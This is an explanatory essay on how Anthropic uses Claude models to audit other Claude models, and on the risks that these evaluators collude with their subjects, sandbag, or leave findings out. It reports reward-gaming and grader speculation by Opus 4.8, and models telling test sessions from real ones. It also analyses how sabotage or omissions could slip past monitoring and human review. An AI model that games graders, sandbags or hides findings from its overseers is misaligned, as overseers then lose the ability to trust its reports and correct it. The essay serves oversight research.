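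Deliberate interference would also be hard to recognise here, because a code change that made a test slightly too easy would look like an ordinary bug. Anthropic warned that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was developing mitigations but didn't describe them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi supported the release but thought Anthropic's process for judging new models "is breaking down".

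### Who examined Claude Opus 4.8?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, describes in detail how models took part in an alignment assessment, which looks for hidden goals, deception and similar problems. Two other Claude models did much of the work: Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8.

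| Job | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and scoring | Mythos Preview, and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards | Probed Opus 4.8 in about 1,300 scenarios each, 2,600 sessions in all |
| Reviewing training | Opus 4.7 | Summarised several hundred thousand records of Opus 4.8's behaviour in training, and rated each summary for anything surprising or concerning |
| Reviewing the assessment | Mythos Preview | Compared a near-final draft with the staff's internal discussions |

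Anthropic also used interpreters to look for thoughts that Opus 4.8 didn't put into words. One interpreter translated activations into text. Interpreters of this kind usually start as copies of the subject model.

These related models did report unflattering findings about Opus 4.8, though nobody knows how much else they could have reported. In the training review, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what a grader would reward in about one episode in a thousand, even where this conflicted with the task's purpose. The interpreter found signs that the model was thinking about graders in about 5% of the episodes Anthropic sampled, including some where it never mentioned graders. Anthropic called the growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training.

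Checking what Opus 4.7 left out of its summaries would take a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that it had overlooked a serious problem in fewer than 0.1% of the episodes it rated as unremarkable, people would have to read about 3,000 of those episodes, chosen at random, and find no such problem. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours. Anthropic says experts spent "over a hundred hours" on the whole alignment assessment, which included many other tests.

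### Do related evaluators agree for the right reasons?

The two investigators generally produced similar results. According to Anthropic, switching investigators never turned a significant result in favour of one subject model into a significant result against it. This suggests that the findings don't depend on the quirks of a single investigator.

A critic of the card replies that models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. Their agreement would then show that the family is consistent, but not that its judgements are correct. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are successive models from the same developer, so each may judge the other's mistakes to be reasonable. The critic recommends a more diverse set of judges.

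Anthropic accepts that scores from Opus 4.7 may inherit that model's biases, but cites a test of whether the judge gave work higher marks when told that Claude had produced it. The critic answers that this test can detect only favouritism triggered by Claude's name. That seems right. If a judge accepts its successor's wrong answer because it would have given the same answer, it will do so whether or not it is told that Claude wrote it.

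Judges from other developers might have less reason to protect a Claude model, but they could still share its errors, since frontier judges from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

Another drawback of using a model as the investigator is that the subject may recognise the investigator's work. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones inside Anthropic. Anthropic thinks it picked up on subtle clues in the style and plot of model-written text. It had more trouble recognising sessions that continued real work in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for testing. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in its own tests, where Opus 4.8 told real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy.

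Anthropic hopes to make its investigators more capable as the models they assess improve. This should produce more realistic tests and better detection. It also means the investigators will probably remain untrusted, because their capability will increase along with that of their subjects.

### A model's review of the review

Unlike the other tests, Mythos Preview's review of the draft assessment checked Anthropic's account rather than the subject model directly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal channels containing most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns.

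Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and found "no evidence of bad-faith omission". It also noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training by behaving in a certain way only to get a good score. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

A review like this can reveal that staff discussed a problem and then left it out of the published card. But if an interpreter or investigator successfully concealed a problem, the staff would never hear about it, and the review would miss it too. People who rely on the review must also trust Mythos Preview, which helped produce the results under review.

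Anthropic had to instruct Claude to avoid earlier reviews to get a fresh opinion. Without that instruction, Claude found its own review of the equivalent section for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one. Two positive reviews would then have looked like independent evidence, even though one was largely based on the other.

### How does Anthropic assess the risk of sabotage?

Besides system cards, Anthropic writes risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic (2025) published the first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. It covered the risk of sabotage, defined as autonomous, misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

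The pilot considers nine ways in which sabotage could happen. Two concern safety research, which would include work on interpreting other models:

| | Widespread sandbagging | Targeted sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the model might do | Write buggy code, pursue poor ideas and give false conclusions on many small questions | Tamper with a few important experiments |
| How often it would have to act | Often | Rarely |
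| How difficult the actions would be | Easy | Hard |
| Protection from the model's lack of motive | Strong | Moderate |
| Protection from monitoring | Weak | Moderate |
| Other important protection | People take part in the research and review it | None listed |

A collusive interpreter doesn't fit neatly into either category. If asked whether a subject model is safe to release, it may need to omit only one finding, which is easy to do. Anthropic considered targeted sabotage hard partly because the model would have to identify an important opportunity where it was unlikely to be caught. An interpreter's assignment can give it that opportunity. Of the nine pathways, Anthropic rated only leaking confidential information as needing few and simple actions, and this was also the pathway it felt least able to rule out.

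Anthropic's case rested on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide evidence of what it had done during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The first two claims are about limited capability, so much of the argument was the usual one for a trusted model, which stops holding as models improve. By the time Anthropic finalised the pilot, it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the argument didn't cover.

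Monitoring relied largely on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic thought it fairly likely that a model which regularly sandbagged would mention its intentions often enough for someone to notice. But it recognised that a model may not need to write about its motive and method if both are obvious, which would leave monitors with nothing to detect. Choosing a vaguer label for a feature is probably such a case.

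As a further safeguard, Anthropic did not commonly leave any critical part of the research to Claude without frequent human participation and review. It therefore estimated that selective sandbagging would at most triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. This estimate is useful for slow or careless work, but less useful for a missing finding, which could make the conclusion wrong without delaying the research.

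### Why did Anthropic trust its evaluators?

For the automated tests of Opus 4, Anthropic used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, alone or with other models. Anthropic trusted these evaluators mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work. Sonnet 3.7 had also behaved as expected in widespread use, so it was less likely to have subtly sabotaged the tests. This is close to using an older interpreter with a longer record.

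Opus 4 also did some monitoring. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the model would deliberately ignore clear cases of bad behaviour by another model, and in a small test Opus 4 consistently behaved well. The test comes close to measuring c, the chance that an evaluator conceals what it finds, but the misbehaviour was often "cartoonish" and easy to recognise as staged. The test also does not show what the model would do with a doubtful finding, where an omission would be easier to defend.

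Anthropic did not make significant use of interpretability tools in its audit of Opus 4. It hoped to use them more in future because it expected them to give stronger assurance that a model was not undermining evaluations. There is less reason to expect this when the tool is itself a capable model.

### What changed in the 2026 risk reports?

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 explicitly included cases where a model alters the results of safety research "inadvertently". This change is sensible because an accidental error in an interpreter's report can lead to the same bad decision as a deliberate one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) then assessed its models for sabotage alongside other threats.

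Anthropic's confidence has since fallen. In an update on Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still reported no new concerning alignment properties. But the company raised its risk estimate in a 14 August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

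In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents seem to have changed its view more than the planned alignment assessments did. That is a reason for caution when those assessments find no problems, even though the incidents didn't involve interpreters.

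Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of all this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of new information in the August report, some of it alarming, but on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A developer who relies on an interpreter model's report has to make much the same assumption about the model.

### What can outside evaluators add?

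Outside reviewers can find flaws in the argument as well as in the model. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot and could see the passages Anthropic withheld from the public. By asking questions, METR uncovered a misunderstanding within Anthropic about how the company had trained Opus 4. Some of the training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitoring relied on. Anthropic says it has moved away from such training in newer models, and that its work with METR sped up some of the changes.

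METR (2026) continued these reviews by examining the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with unredacted access, and it later reviewed a revised version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked, in its February report, how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it. METR also noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from the kind of staff survey Anthropic used. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

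Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. An evaluator from a competitor has less reason to favour the model being tested, and it may use tests that the model's developer didn't think of. But the exchange tested behaviour, so it doesn't show how one company's interpreter would handle activations from another company's model. A developer may hesitate to give a competitor the access this would require.

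Outside evaluators could avoid this problem by working inside the company, because the model's weights wouldn't have to leave. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Neither company appears to have published findings from them by early October.

The value of outside reviewers will depend on what they can examine. If they receive only an interpreter's final report, they will be no more likely than other readers to notice an omission. They would need the full logs, and ideally the activations, so that they could run their own interpreter. They would also have to choose that interpreter carefully, since using the developer's own model to read the logs would bring back much of the collusion risk.

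### How much of the work do people still understand?

Anthropic's 2025 argument depended on people taking part in the research. The pilot listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including one in which models did nearly all the important work in a critical safety function and no human expert routinely reviewed that work in enough depth to spot serious problems.

Anthropic has since delegated much more. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. That same month, it described its automated researchers, which are AI agents that carry out research. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development,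 up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% figure. The models might overrate Claude's contribution or apply the definition of leading too strictly, so it would help to have people rate a random sample of the same work. Even an accurate figure would show only how often Claude directs the work. The risk of sabotage depends more on how carefully people review the work than on who leads it. People could carefully review everything Claude leads, or approve a colleague's project after barely reading the code Claude wrote for it.

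Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects and a person approves every one. If the reviewers understand only half of those 26 well enough to notice a serious error, the other 13 have had no meaningful check, although they are recorded as approved by a person.

*Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) proposes testing whether people still understand the work they approve. For instance, an auditor might ask a reviewer to predict how removing one step from an experiment would change its result, then run the experiment without that step to check. Reviewers who often predicted wrongly could not be relied on to catch a misleading analysis.

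A reviewer could correctly explain every experiment in an interpreter's report without knowing that the interpreter ran another and left it out. An audit could test whether reviewers notice such omissions by removing an important result from some reports before people review them, then counting how often the reviewers ask for it or find it in the log.
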